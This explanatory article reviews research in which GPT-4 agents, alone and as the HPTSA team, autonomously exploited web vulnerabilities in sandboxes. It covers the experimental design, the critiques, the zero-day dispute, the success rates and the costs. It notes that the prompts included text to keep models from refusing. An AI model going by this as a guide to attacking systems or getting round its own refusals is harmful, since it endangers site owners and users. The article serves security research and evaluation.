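# "Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities" (Fang et al., 2024)

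## Before June 2024: web vulnerabilities, AI agents and two disputed experiments

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* is a computer security paper by Richard Fang, Rohan Bindu, Akul Gupta, Qiusi Zhan and Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They reported in June 2024 that a team of AI agents running on GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) from OpenAI, could exploit real flaws in web software without being given a description of them. Two months earlier, four of the five had found that a single GPT-4 agent nearly always failed at this task. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the new result interesting research in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security.

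### Vulnerabilities and scanners

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its maker did not intend. Exploiting a vulnerability means using it in this way, and security people also call the code or steps for doing so "an exploit". A flaw that becomes public usually gets its own numbered record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, partner organisations around the world publish these records so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue. A record describes the flaw but often does not explain how to exploit it, so an attacker who starts from the record may have to work out the steps.

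Most websites have a front end, which runs in the visitor's browser, and a back end, the remote servers that usually hold the sensitive data. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker plants a script in a trusted site, and other visitors' browsers run it. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into an input such as a login form, and the site's database runs them. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attacker tricks a logged-in user into sending the site a request they didn't intend. All three are old but still common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks them first, second and third.

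An attacker who knows about a class of flaw still has to find the page and input where a particular site has it. Security testers automate part of this search with vulnerability scanners. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest*, an analysis of these tools, describes the usual method. The scanner crawls a site to list every page it can reach and every place that accepts input, then submits crafted inputs and checks the responses for signs of a flaw. ZAP is a widely used open-source scanner, and Burp Suite is a commercial one. A more specialised tool, sqlmap, finds SQL injection flaws and can use them to extract the contents of a database.

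### How an LLM agent works

An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses again. On a website, an agent might open the home page, submit a login form and use the resulting error message to choose its next step. The Illinois group used a common version of this loop called ReAct.

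A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, which limits how long the loop can run. This text, called the context, grows with each action, and web pages make it grow fast because the raw code of one page can be very long.

### February 2024: practice websites

The group first tested such an agent in February 2024, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). They set up practice websites in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack harms nobody. The sites had 15 vulnerabilities, which the researchers rated from easy to hard. The agent had a browser, a command line, a Python interpreter and six public documents about web hacking, and the whole system took as few as 85 lines of code. The researchers told the agent to hack the site, but not which flaw to look for.

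For each flaw, the researchers set a goal, such as stealing private user data, and gave the agent five attempts of up to ten minutes each. They counted the flaw as exploited if any attempt reached the goal, a measure called pass at 5, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%), and 42.7% of its individual attempts succeeded. The older GPT-3.5 exploited one flaw, and eight open-source models exploited none. GPT-4 succeeded every time on the simple SQL injection and on CSRF, which the researchers attributed to the number of textbook examples probably in its training data. One kind of successful database attack took 44 actions on average, including false starts. Without either the documents or the detailed instructions, the success rate fell to 13%.

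They then tried the agent on about 50 live websites. They chose older sites, which they expected to be poorly maintained, and left out those that were plainly not vulnerable. The agent found one XSS flaw, on a site that recorded no personal information. The authors tried to contact the site's creator but could not find an address.

The paper also compares costs, though the comparison is rougher than it looks. A successful attack cost $9.81 on average in model fees, against about $80 for a human analyst. The authors based the human figure on their own guess of 20 minutes per check, multiplied by five attempts.

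On 19 February, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a rebuttal, *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024), arguing that tools such as sqlmap and Burp already find and exploit the same classes of flaw by brute force. A web server normally answers a bad request with an error code and carries on, so an attacker can fail hundreds of times and keep trying. One of the original paper's main examples was a "blind" SQL injection, in which the site returns little or nothing to guide the attacker. Rohlf recalled automating that kind of attack more than 15 years earlier. The researchers had run none of the existing tools on their practice sites, so they had no baseline for showing that GPT-4 gave an attacker any advantage. Rohlf conceded that on several flaws the agent needed about as many actions as he would expect from a conventional tool, or slightly fewer.

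Rohlf also complained that readers did not know how complex the practice sites were, what language their code was in, or how their makers had configured them. The discovery of one flaw in 50 live sites did not reassure him. He described that flaw as not exploitable, whereas the paper's authors said only that they had found no concrete harm.

The missing baseline is the most damaging of these points. A score of 73% is hard to interpret without knowing what sqlmap or Burp would have scored on the same sites. But a person normally decides when to run sqlmap and what to target, while the GPT-4 agent had to decide this itself, so a fair comparison would also have to count the person's work.

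### April 2024: known flaws in real software

The group's next paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu et al., 2024), moved to real software and did include conventional tools. It studied flaws that are public but not yet patched on a given system. The group collected 15 in open-source software that it could reproduce in a sandbox. Fourteen came from the CVE catalogue, and the other was ACIDRain, an attack that exploits the timing of database operations. Thieves had used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The set covered websites, Python packages and software for running containers (isolated compartments on a server), and more than half of the flaws were rated "high" or "critical" in severity. Eleven became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, so the model could not have memorised them.

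Given the CVE description, a single GPT-4 agent of 91 lines of code exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five attempts. It succeeded in 40% of individual attempts. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none of the flaws. The GPT-4 agent failed on two flaws. One was in a collaboration platform whose menus the agent could not operate. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, which the authors thought might have confused the agent because its instructions were in English.

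Two security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also scored zero, but this is weak evidence. The authors could not run them on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, and acknowledged that the tools cannot exploit flaws autonomously. They also did not test sqlmap, the tool Rohlf had named for SQL injection.

Then the authors took the descriptions away. GPT-4 now exploited one flaw of the 15, or 7%.

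The 87% figure made headlines, and Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) warned that hackers could now automate exploits for public flaws "in minutes flat". But Kang said in the same article that the agent did nothing an expert human could not do. *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024), a university news story, reports that he had meanwhile talked to policymakers and congressional staff about the research. In that story, Kang proposed that OpenAI offer the public a limited model and keep a less restricted one for authorised developers.

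Rohlf replied to the April paper on 21 April in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). His main objection was that the agent might simply have fetched existing exploits from the web, since the paper's diagram listed web search among its tools. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the US National Vulnerability Database linked to them from its entries. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had proved useful for joining existing pieces of code, which he considered a legitimate use, but had not shown that it could write exploits from a description. In a small test, he gave GPT-4 only the CVE description of one flaw. It failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contain.

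Web search also weakens the authors' safeguard against memorised answers, because the agent can look up a flaw that became public after the model's training. The technology news site The Stack drew this point from Rohlf's analysis. The objection does not undermine the whole result. The agent succeeded on 13 flaws and Rohlf found exploits for 11, so at least two of the successes involved flaws for which he had found none. Determining how the agent exploited the others would require its logs, which the authors had not published.

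In February, Fang and colleagues cited a custom in computer security to explain why they held material back. Researchers describe a method in general terms but withhold the code and detailed steps, so that defenders have time to act. Fang and colleagues judged that the risks of full release outweighed the benefits, and offered details to researchers on request. By April they had a further reason, as OpenAI had seen their findings before publication and had explicitly asked them not to release the prompts (the written instructions to the model) to the broader public.

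Rohlf accepted that the decision was theirs, but he doubted that release would put anyone at risk. He argued that the attacks were not new and that defenders should assume criminals already have similar tools, so secrecy mostly hurt the people trying to check the claims. He had a point about checking, at least. Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, told The Stack that the April paper showed "no real evidence", and complained that it contained no test results and no account of how the exploitation worked.

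Rohlf wrote both pieces before the June paper appeared, and they concern only the February and April experiments. The June paper does not mention him, but it bears on his main objection. Fang and colleagues wrote that they had manually ensured the agents did not look up the vulnerabilities, through search engines or otherwise, though readers again had to take their word for it.

He also concluded more broadly in April that there was little evidence that LLM agents could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws. That was reasonable at the time, but later models have made it outdated. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had used 18 recent Firefox security patches to autonomously build eight working exploits for the flaws the patches fixed.

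### The question the April paper left open

The April agent's success rate fell from 87% to 7% without the vulnerability descriptions, yet the February agent had exploited 11 of 15 flaws without being told what they were. Real software is much larger and messier than a practice site, which probably explains much of the difference. In one successful attack on a WordPress plugin, with the description supplied, the April agent took 100 steps and spent 70 of them finding its way around.

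Fang and colleagues looked at where the agent went wrong without a description of the vulnerability. It identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five, so discovery was a large part of the problem but not all of it. The agent averaged 21.3 actions without the description and 24.3 with it, although searching for a flaw should take more steps than attacking a known one. The researchers suspected that the agent was running out of context. In an average run, the model received 347,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), because the tools returned whole web pages and logs, and produced 1,700.

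They also saw that the agent recovered badly from a wrong choice. Without a description, it would list several possible attacks, settle on one and fail to go back to the rest. It had shown signs of this in February, when it tried one XSS attack only if it happened to start with it, and succeeded once in five attempts. The agent did not always get stuck, since Fang and colleagues had also described February runs in which GPT-4 dropped a failing attack and switched to another.

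The authors based this diagnosis on watching one agent. They had not tested whether a longer context or a different design would improve the results. They suggested adding a separate planning component and subagents, which are further agents that the main one can launch to handle part of a task. Their June paper examined whether this would be enough for GPT-4 to find and exploit a real flaw that nobody had described to it. They call this the zero-day setting, though their use of the term is disputed.

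## June 2024: how the team of agents worked and what it was tested on

On 2 June 2024, Fang and colleagues introduced HPTSA, short for Hierarchical Planning and Task-Specific Agents. The April agent had explored a site, chosen an attack and carried it out alone. HPTSA divides this work among agents on three levels. A revised version of the paper, with Yuxuan Zhu as first author, appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a peer-reviewed conference on computational linguistics. It describes the same design but includes several details that are not in the 2024 preprint.

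### The planner, the manager and the specialists

The top-level planner explores the website and decides which kinds of vulnerability to try on which pages. For example, it might conclude that the login page looks weak and direct the other agents there.

The planner sends its instructions to the manager, which chooses the agents to carry out the attacks. The manager also reads the results of earlier runs. It can then run the same agent again with more detailed instructions, or pass what that agent learned to a different one.

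Six specialist agents carry out the attacks. Four each handle one class of flaw: XSS, SQL injection, CSRF, and server-side template injection (SSTI), in which a site treats a visitor's input as part of the template it uses to build its pages. The fifth operates the ZAP scanner, and the sixth is a generic web-hacking agent for everything else.

Each specialist could use a command line, manage files and control a browser through a program called Playwright. In 2024 the SQL injection specialist did not have sqlmap, because some of sqlmap's tests ran longer than the ten minutes OpenAI's service allowed. The revised paper lists sqlmap among that specialist's tools. The researchers also gave each specialist five or six documents collected from the web. They wrote all the prompts from one template, which they adapted to each target.

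The agents exchanged messages through LangGraph, an off-the-shelf library. To save tokens, the researchers' program removed images, styling and other irrelevant parts of web pages before passing them to an agent. This would help a single agent too, but Fang and colleagues do not say whether the one in their comparison received trimmed pages, so some of the team's advantage may have come from the trimming.

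The three levels are mainly there so that the attacking agent doesn't have to backtrack, which the April agent did badly. Fang and colleagues had seen this with a CSRF flaw in flusity-CMS, a program for managing website content. An HPTSA specialist tries only its own kind of attack and stops, and the manager decides whether to repeat the attempt or call another specialist. This should also help with the limited context, since no single agent has to keep the full record of every failed attempt.

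### Nine runs against flusity-CMS

The June benchmark included the same CSRF flaw and an XSS flaw in the same software. The CSRF flaw is in the site's admin panel. A logged-in administrator who opens a file from the attacker unknowingly adds a menu to the site. The XSS flaw is in an add-on for picture galleries. Fang and colleagues summarise one trace, the log of what the agents did, in which HPTSA exploited both flaws. They call the agent in charge the "supervisor" here, apparently meaning the manager.

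The supervisor first called the XSS specialist three times, with only a general instruction to look for XSS. In the first run, the specialist logged in with an account the researchers had supplied, but it never opened the admin panel and finished with a list of ideas. In the second run, it opened the panel, wrote a post containing a script, and published it on the main page. This was a successful XSS attack, but it used a different flaw from the one under test. In the third run, the specialist again planted a script in a post, then moved on to the add-ons and exploited the gallery flaw.

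The supervisor then called the SQL injection specialist three times, again with general instructions. Each run began with a failed attack on the login page. In the second and third runs, the specialist then logged in and tried other inputs, but those attempts also failed.

The CSRF specialist received the narrower task of concentrating on the menus and actions in the admin panel. In its first run, it created a menu in the normal way, checked that the menu existed, and exploited the CSRF flaw by building an attack that would make an administrator's browser repeat the same steps. Its other two runs targeted post creation and failed.

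Fang and colleagues conclude that HPTSA can combine information from several runs, much as an expert human tester would. Their best evidence is the CSRF task, where the supervisor had evidently identified the admin panel as worth attacking. They attribute this to the SQL injection runs, although the XSS specialist had already worked in the panel twice. The improvement across the three XSS runs is harder to interpret, because the summary does not include the messages between the agents, and a third attempt with the same general instruction might have reached the gallery by chance.

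Simply retrying clearly did matter for another flaw, in changedetection.io, a service that watches web pages for changes. An agent could exploit this flaw only from one particular page. Several runs failed because the agent never went to that page, and retrying gave it more chances to get there.

The accidental success in the second XSS run is the closest the agents came in the paper to discovering a flaw that the researchers had not selected. The researchers do not say whether anyone had reported it before. It may not have been a serious flaw, since some content management systems deliberately let trusted users publish scripts. It presumably did not count towards the results, because the researchers scored the catalogued flaws. Scoring this way can understate what an agent can do, because a real attacker would not care which flaw worked.

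### Two flaws the team never reached

Fang and colleagues describe two flaws that HPTSA could not exploit, both of which involved finding the right address. The first was in alf.io, an open-source ticket reservation system. According to *CVE-2024-25635* (2024), the entry for the flaw by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, the owner of one organisation could view the users and access keys of other organisations' owners. To do this, an attacker has to request a specific address in the system's API, the interface through which other programs communicate with it. The address was not on the website or in alf.io's public documentation, which the agents did not have. The generic specialist, meant to catch flaws outside the other specialists' classes, never found it.

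The April experiment included the same flaw. Its single agent was given the CVE description, which includes the address, and succeeded. So GPT-4 could carry out this attack when given the address, and adding more agents did not make up for leaving it out.

The second failure was an SQL injection flaw in the user-management section of an application from Sourcecodester, a site that distributes free source code. The affected page's address was also hard to discover, and the page had no visible input fields. Agents and conventional scanners usually look for SQL injection where a page has a box to type in, so they were unlikely to test this one.

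The authors suggest that future specialists should concentrate on particular page types and look for hidden addresses, by brute force if necessary. Human testers already use tools that guess common addresses, so adding such a search would have been a fairly small change. HPTSA's planner could divide up the parts of a site it had seen, but it had no systematic way to find the rest.

### How the researchers built the benchmark

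Fang and colleagues chose reproducible flaws in open-source web software, each with a clear trigger that showed whether an attack had succeeded. They left out the Python packages used in the April test because testing attacks on those requires extra code around them. The revised paper adds that the researchers had to be able to exploit each flaw by hand. As in April, they ran all the attacks in a sandbox.

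The preprint's text mentions 15 flaws, but its tables list 14. Four are XSS flaws, three are SQL injection flaws and two are CSRF flaws, and the team had a specialist agent for each of these types. The other five include an information leak in PrestaShop, which runs online shops, and a flaw in the music server Navidrome that lets one user impersonate another. None is labeled SSTI, although the team also had an SSTI specialist. Severity scores range from 4.2 to 9.8 out of 10, with eight flaws rated medium, four high and two critical.

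All 14 vulnerabilities became public between 1 February and 15 May 2024. The agents ran on a version of GPT-4 Turbo whose training data, according to OpenAI, ended in December 2023, so unlike in April, the model could not have memorised any of the CVE records.

Four of the flaws had also been in the April test: the flusity-CMS CSRF flaw, the alf.io flaw, and one each in Travel Journal and the accounting program LedgerSMB. The overlap makes the two experiments easier to compare. It also means that the researchers had seen a single agent struggle with part of the benchmark before they designed the team, and their April paper used the flusity-CMS flaw to argue for subagents. The team may therefore do better on the flaws that the single agent failed to exploit than on new ones, though it still failed on the alf.io flaw.

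The researchers read the traces to decide whether an attack had succeeded. In the revised paper, Fang and colleagues specify that they checked both that the agent had identified the flaw and that it had exploited it. Reading by hand suits such varied attacks, but it involves some judgement. They have not published the full traces or their code, so nobody outside the group can repeat the check.

### What "zero-day" means here

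Every flaw in the benchmark had a public CVE record. The title calls them "zero-day vulnerabilities" because the agents had not been told about them. Many readers took the term to mean flaws that nobody knew about. New Atlas' *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate*, for example, described them as vulnerabilities "that aren't yet known".

A zero-day attack usually means one that exploits a vulnerability before its public disclosure. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) uses this definition, and NIST's glossary similarly defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a "previously unknown" vulnerability. Such attacks are dangerous because defenders have no patch to install and antivirus software has no signature to match. The 18 vulnerabilities that Bilge and Dumitras studied had been under attack for an average of 312 days before disclosure.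 The vulnerabilities in the HPTSA benchmark, however, were disclosed before the agents attacked them, and at least some had fixes. For example, the alf.io record names the version that fixes the flaw.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that usage of "zero-day vulnerability" varies between sources, but they give two conflicting definitions themselves. The body of the paper defines it as a vulnerability "unknown to the deployer" of the system, while the abstract defines it as one unknown to the agent ahead of time. The experiment fits only the abstract's definition, because anyone running the software could have looked up the flaws.

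Schneier read "zero-day" in another way, writing on Schneier on Security that the models "aren't finding new vulnerabilities" and were exploiting zero-days in the sense that they had not been trained on them. He suggested imagining such a system combined with another AI that does find new flaws in code. In the comments, one reader insisted that a zero-day must be unpublished, and another answered that the authors had defined their term and were free to use it. Schneier's remark is accurate about the catalogued flaws, but it can make the task sound easier than it was, because the agents still had to discover which flaw a site had and where.

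The best argument for the paper's use of "zero-day" comes from a later benchmark, *CVE-Bench* (2025). Its designers reason that attackers know different amounts about a vulnerability at different stages of its life, and that a test can simulate each stage by controlling what information the agent receives. In their "zero-day scenario" the agent gets no information about the flaw, and in their "one-day scenario" it gets the public description. If the flaw was not in the agent's training data and the agent cannot look it up, the task is much the same as if nobody had discovered the flaw. Researchers also need to know the flaw themselves to score the attempt reliably.

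The simulation is still imperfect. People had already found and reported every flaw in the benchmark, and such flaws may well be easier to find than those still hidden. The researchers also picked only software they knew to be vulnerable, whereas someone searching for a true zero-day may spend weeks on a program and find nothing.

The usage has spread anyway. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, treats "zero-day prompts" as a standard test setting and lists one such result from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), on decoy systems that trap AI attackers, describes 20 test tasks that an agent can solve under "zero-day conditions". One of them uses a vulnerability with a CVE number from 2017, and a recent model has probably seen discussions of a flaw that old. Fang and colleagues took care to avoid this problem,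 but the term no longer guarantees that a flaw is new to the model. It is clearer to say that HPTSA exploited known vulnerabilities in a zero-day setting.

### How much help the agents had

In *AutoPentest*, a paper on another team of hacking agents, Henke (2025) objected to the term "zero-day" because the flaws were publicly known. Henke also made the more serious charge that the researchers had put the official CVE description into the agents' prompts, which would make the zero-day claim "questionable". This seems to be a misreading, because Fang and colleagues report giving the description only to a comparison agent, which they used to estimate the best performance they could expect.

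In the preprint, Fang and colleagues write that they "modified" the prompts for each vulnerability, but they don't say how. In the revised paper, they explain that the changes gave the agents information they needed for the attack, such as a user account.

An account can help a lot. On flusity-CMS, it gave access to the admin panel, which contained both catalogued flaws. An outsider attacking a real site would first have to obtain such a login, which could be harder than anything the agents did after logging in. The advantage was smaller for the CSRF flaw, because an attacker can install a private copy of open-source software and study its admin panel there. Clients often give professional testers accounts, so the set-up resembles a commissioned security test more than an attack by a stranger.

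The list of documents in the revised paper's appendix consists of general material, such as a book on SQL injection, conference talks on CSRF and a beginner's guide called *Web Hacking 101*. Every item with a publication date is from 2023 or earlier, before any of the flaws became public. This makes the documents look less suspicious than they do in the preprint, where Fang and colleagues write that they searched the web for documents relevant to "the specific vulnerability at hand", which could mean write-ups of the flaws under test. According to the reference list, the researchers consulted several of the undated items on 19 May 2024, two weeks before the preprint, so the first version of HPTSA probably used much the same collection. However, the appendix has only one to four titles for each specialist it covers, fewer than the five or six that the paper mentions.

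The prompts are harder to judge because the authors again withheld them, and the revised paper only outlines them. All the agents received a general instruction to find and exploit vulnerabilities, along with text meant to keep the model from refusing. The manager's prompt also described what each specialist could do. Nothing in the outline points to a particular flaw, and the flusity-CMS trace offers some independent evidence that the prompts didn't either. The supervisor spent three of its nine runs on SQL injection, which was not one of the flaws under test on that site. It would have had little reason to do so if its prompt had named the flaws.

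## June 2024 to March 2026: results, costs and the lower figures of the revised paper

In the 2024 preprint, Fang and colleagues reported that HPTSA exploited 53% of the vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts (pass at 5) and succeeded in 33.3% of single attempts (pass at 1). In the revised paper, the figures are 42% and 18%.

| System | Preprint, pass at 5 | Preprint, pass at 1 | Revised, pass at 5 | Revised, pass at 1 |
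|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPTSA with GPT-4 | 53% | 33.3% | 42% | 18% |
| Single GPT-4 agent, no description | 20%* | 7%* | 21%* | 4%* |
| Single GPT-4 agent, with description | 73%* | – | 79%* | – |
| HPTSA with o3 | not tested | not tested | 36% | 16% |
| HPTSA with Llama 3.1 405B | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| HPTSA with Qwen 2.5 72B | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
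| ZAP and Metasploit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Estimates calculated from the ratios that Fang and colleagues print. They show the values themselves only as bars in charts.

The paper's best-known comparison is between the team, HPTSA, and a single agent without a description. On pass at 1, HPTSA did 4.5 times better in the preprint and 4.3 times better in the revised paper. On pass at 5, the paper's primary metric, the advantage was 2.7 times and then 2.0 times. The single agent with a description also received the addresses of the vulnerable pages, a detail added in the revised paper. It exploited 1.4 times as many flaws as HPTSA in the preprint and 1.8 times as many in the revision.

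Fang and colleagues don't publish the counts behind these rates, but the samples are small enough to reconstruct them. Five attempts on each of 14 flaws make 70 in total. The revised figures fit 13 successes for HPTSA, spread over six flaws, if the authors cut off the decimals in the percentages instead of rounding. The single agent without a description would have had three successes, each on a different flaw.

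The zeros at the bottom of the table are hard to interpret. As in April, ZAP was likely to score badly because the authors counted only exploitation. They still did not run sqlmap by itself, although three of the flaws were SQL injections, so Rohlf's complaint about missing baselines remains partly unanswered. They included MetaGPT, a general-purpose system for running teams of agents, to show that HPTSA's design suits hacking better, but they do not describe what tools or documents they gave it. The two open-source models often repeated the same wrong approach, and Llama also refused 31% of the time, which partly explains its score.

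### What changed between the versions

Fang et al. had posted a revision covering 14 vulnerabilities and giving the 4.3-fold figure by 30 March 2025, a year before the conference. Qiusi Zhan is no longer among the authors, and Yuxuan Zhu, Antony Kellermann and Philip Li have joined.

The revised paper replaces two of the preprint's vulnerabilities, an SQL injection flaw in WPZest and a code-execution flaw in Reportico. The replacements are an SQL injection flaw in Dolibarr, a business management program, and a flaw in the monitoring software Zabbix that lets a user gain extra privileges. Both are rated critical, whereas the flaws they replaced were rated high and medium. The revised paper justifies its new rule of exploiting each flaw by hand on the grounds that some flaws cannot be reproduced once the affected version of a package is no longer available. It does not say whether this is why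 the two were dropped.

There may have been a third change, because the preprint's success rates fit the 15 vulnerabilities in its text, not the 14 in its tables. Eight of 15 is 53%, while seven of 14 is 50% and eight of 14 is 57%. The 33.3% rate is also exactly 25 of 75 attempts. The researchers therefore probably tested a fifteenth vulnerability that they never named.

Fang and colleagues do not explain why the success rates fell, and the revised conference paper doesn't mention the earlier rates. Neither version gives results for each vulnerability, so readers can't tell whether HPTSA did worse on the flaws common to both or whether the revised test set left out some easy ones. The lower score is more surprising because the specialist with sqlmap had gained a tool. The pass at 5 results for the two single-agent comparisons hardly changed. In both versions, the printed ratios fit three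 flaws exploited by the agent without a description and 11 by the agent with one.

### Removing parts of the team

Fang et al. also ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. In the preprint, replacing the specialists with a single generic hacking agent cut pass at 1 by a factor of four and pass at 5 by 27%. Removing the specialists' documents also cut pass at 1 by a factor of four, and cut pass at 5 by 20%.

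In the revised paper, each of these changes reduced pass at 1 by a factor of 2.1. Pass at 5 fell by 50% without the specialists and by 20% without the documents. The authors do not say whether their percentages are relative or in percentage points, so the specialists may not have become more important for pass at 5 than they were in the preprint. A 27-point drop in the preprint would be four of the 15 flaws, or half of the eight that HPTSA had exploited, the same proportion as in the revision.

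The revised paper adds a test that removes the hierarchy and calls the specialists at random. Pass at 1 fell 13-fold and pass at 5 sixfold, which is consistent with a single success in 70 attempts. A second success would have made the 13-fold drop 6.5-fold, so the exact multiple means little, but a fall from 13 successes to one is still large. The uncoordinated specialists apparently did worse than the single general agent, which succeeded three times.

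This supports the authors' view that a model has to decide which specialist to send where. It doesn't show whether the planner or the manager matters more, because the test removed both. The authors also don't state how many specialists the random version could call in each attempt. HPTSA made nine specialist runs in the flusity-CMS trace, and a version limited to one or two would have had far fewer chances to pick the right kind of attack.

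The same concern applies to the main comparison, since one HPTSA attempt can contain several tries and the single agent gets only one. It is less serious because HPTSA did not cost several times as much. An average run cost $4.39, against $3.52 for the single agent in the April experiment. However, HPTSA received trimmed web pages, which probably let it take more steps for the same money.

### A newer model that did no better

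For an appendix to the revised paper, the authors replaced GPT-4 with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. They changed only the opening of the prompts, to reduce refusals, which fell to 2.9%. HPTSA with o3 had a pass at 1 of 16% and a pass at 5 of 36%, both slightly below the GPT-4 results.

After reading the traces, the authors blamed the documents. In 30% of attempts, o3 copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the site it was attacking, and it often received "404 Not Found" errors because the pages it requested did not exist. They conclude that HPTSA needs a model that can adapt to its context. This is plausible, but they give no figure for how often GPT-4 copied commands. Running o3 without the documents, as they had done with GPT-4, would have tested the explanation, but they report no such test.

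With o3, the benchmark also no longer guaranteed that the flaws were unknown to the agent. OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *o3*, gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024. All 14 flaws in the revised benchmark became public between 1 February and 24 May 2024, so o3 could have seen their CVE records in training. The revised paper does not discuss this possibility. Given the scores, any such knowledge evidently did not help much.

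The appendix describes the o3 results twice, apparently because a draft paragraph was left in. One paragraph puts the pass at 5 gap between the models at 8.6% and the other at 6%. Within five attempts, GPT-4 exploited six vulnerabilities and o3 exploited five. The single-attempt rates are consistent with 13 successes for GPT-4 and 11 for o3. These results are far too close to show that GPT-4 was the better model for the job, or that reasoning models gain nothing from HPTSA.

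### How much 14 vulnerabilities can show

The small benchmark makes all of these comparisons uncertain. Six successes in 14 give a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 21% to 67% for HPTSA's true success rate on flaws of this kind. The preprint's eight of 15 give about 30% to 75%. The two intervals mostly overlap, so chance alone could account for the drop in pass at 5 between the versions. Fang and colleagues report no intervals, and these are calculated here from the reconstructed counts.

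The team's advantage over a single agent is also uncertain on pass at 5, where HPTSA exploited six flaws and the single agent three. In the case most favourable to HPTSA, it would have exploited the same three flaws as the single agent and three more. Even then, if the two systems were equally good, a split of three to nothing in either direction would occur a quarter of the time. The gap in single attempts, 13 successes against three, is more convincing. But attempts on the same flaw are not independent, since an agent that can exploit a flaw once will often do it again, so the 70 attempts provide less evidence than 70 independent tests would.

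The intervals also account only for chance, so they leave out any bias in how the researchers picked the flaws. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that web flaws in open-source software may be a biased sample and call for a more comprehensive benchmark.

The evidence still supports the paper's basic claim that a team of GPT-4 agents can sometimes exploit a real flaw without being given a description of it. A few verified successes are enough to show this, and the researchers report more than a few. The evidence is much weaker as a measure of how often such teams succeed.

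### What an exploit cost

Both versions of the paper estimate cost from the tokens the model read and wrote. GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and an average run cost $4.39. Dividing by the 18% success rate gives $24.39 per successful exploit. The paper assumes that a human expert would take 1.5 hours to explore a website at $50 an hour, which comes to $75, about three times as much.

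Fang and colleagues already use the 18% figure in the preprint, although a few pages earlier they give HPTSA's overall success rate as 33.3%, and they do not explain the mismatch. At 33.3%, a success would have cost about $13. In the revised paper they remove the mismatch by reporting 18% throughout, but they keep the cost per run at exactly $4.39 even though two flaws and one specialist's tools had changed. They probably carried the cost figure over from 2024.

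Fang et al. caution that they are not estimating the full cost of a real attack. Their figure excludes the work of building the system, collecting the documents, adapting the prompts to each target and reading the traces to see which attacks had worked. It also excludes runs against sites with no vulnerabilities and the cost of obtaining user accounts.

Cost per success also makes HPTSA look cheaper, because it counts repeated successes on the same flaw when an attacker needs only one. Making all five attempts on all 14 flaws would cost about $307, or $51 for each of the six flaws exploited, although an attacker who stopped after the first success would pay less. The cost of a human expert is also uncertain, because the authors assumed the 1.5 hours and treated every session as if it produced an exploit. An expert might fail too, but might also find the hidden addresses that HPTSA never reached.

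The open-source models were cheaper to run, at $0.30 for Llama and $1.41 for Qwen, but neither had any successes, so their cost per exploit can't be calculated.

In 2024 the authors expected an agent at GPT-4's level to become three to six times cheaper within one to two years. They based this on recent price cuts for GPT-3.5 and the low price of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The revised paper makes the same forecast for an agent at the level of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and cites newer examples.

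The original forecast has held up well on token prices. OpenAI lists o3 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, which is one-fifth and just over a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's prices, and o3 performed about as well inside HPTSA. Broader data suggest that the forecast was too cautious. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year. The decline slows to 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old, but even that rate would produce a sixfold fall in about 14 months. Epoch AI, the research group that published their work, had earlier found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year.

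How fast the cost of using models falls depends heavily on what one measures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on another. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Louis Yiven Zhu (2026) adjusted posted prices for model quality and found that they fell at a rate equivalent to roughly halving each year over 2025 and 2026. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens.

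This matters for HPTSA because o3 is a reasoning model and Fang and colleagues do not give its cost per run. None of these price studies measure hacking, either. An agent as good as the one in the preprint almost certainly costs less to run now than in June 2024, but nobody has shown how far the cost has fallen from $24.

### Code, prompts and replication

The revised paper says the authors kept the code and prompts private because OpenAI had asked them to keep the agents confidential. They had also reported their findings to OpenAI. The preprint does not discuss this, but OpenAI had made a similar request about the April prompts.

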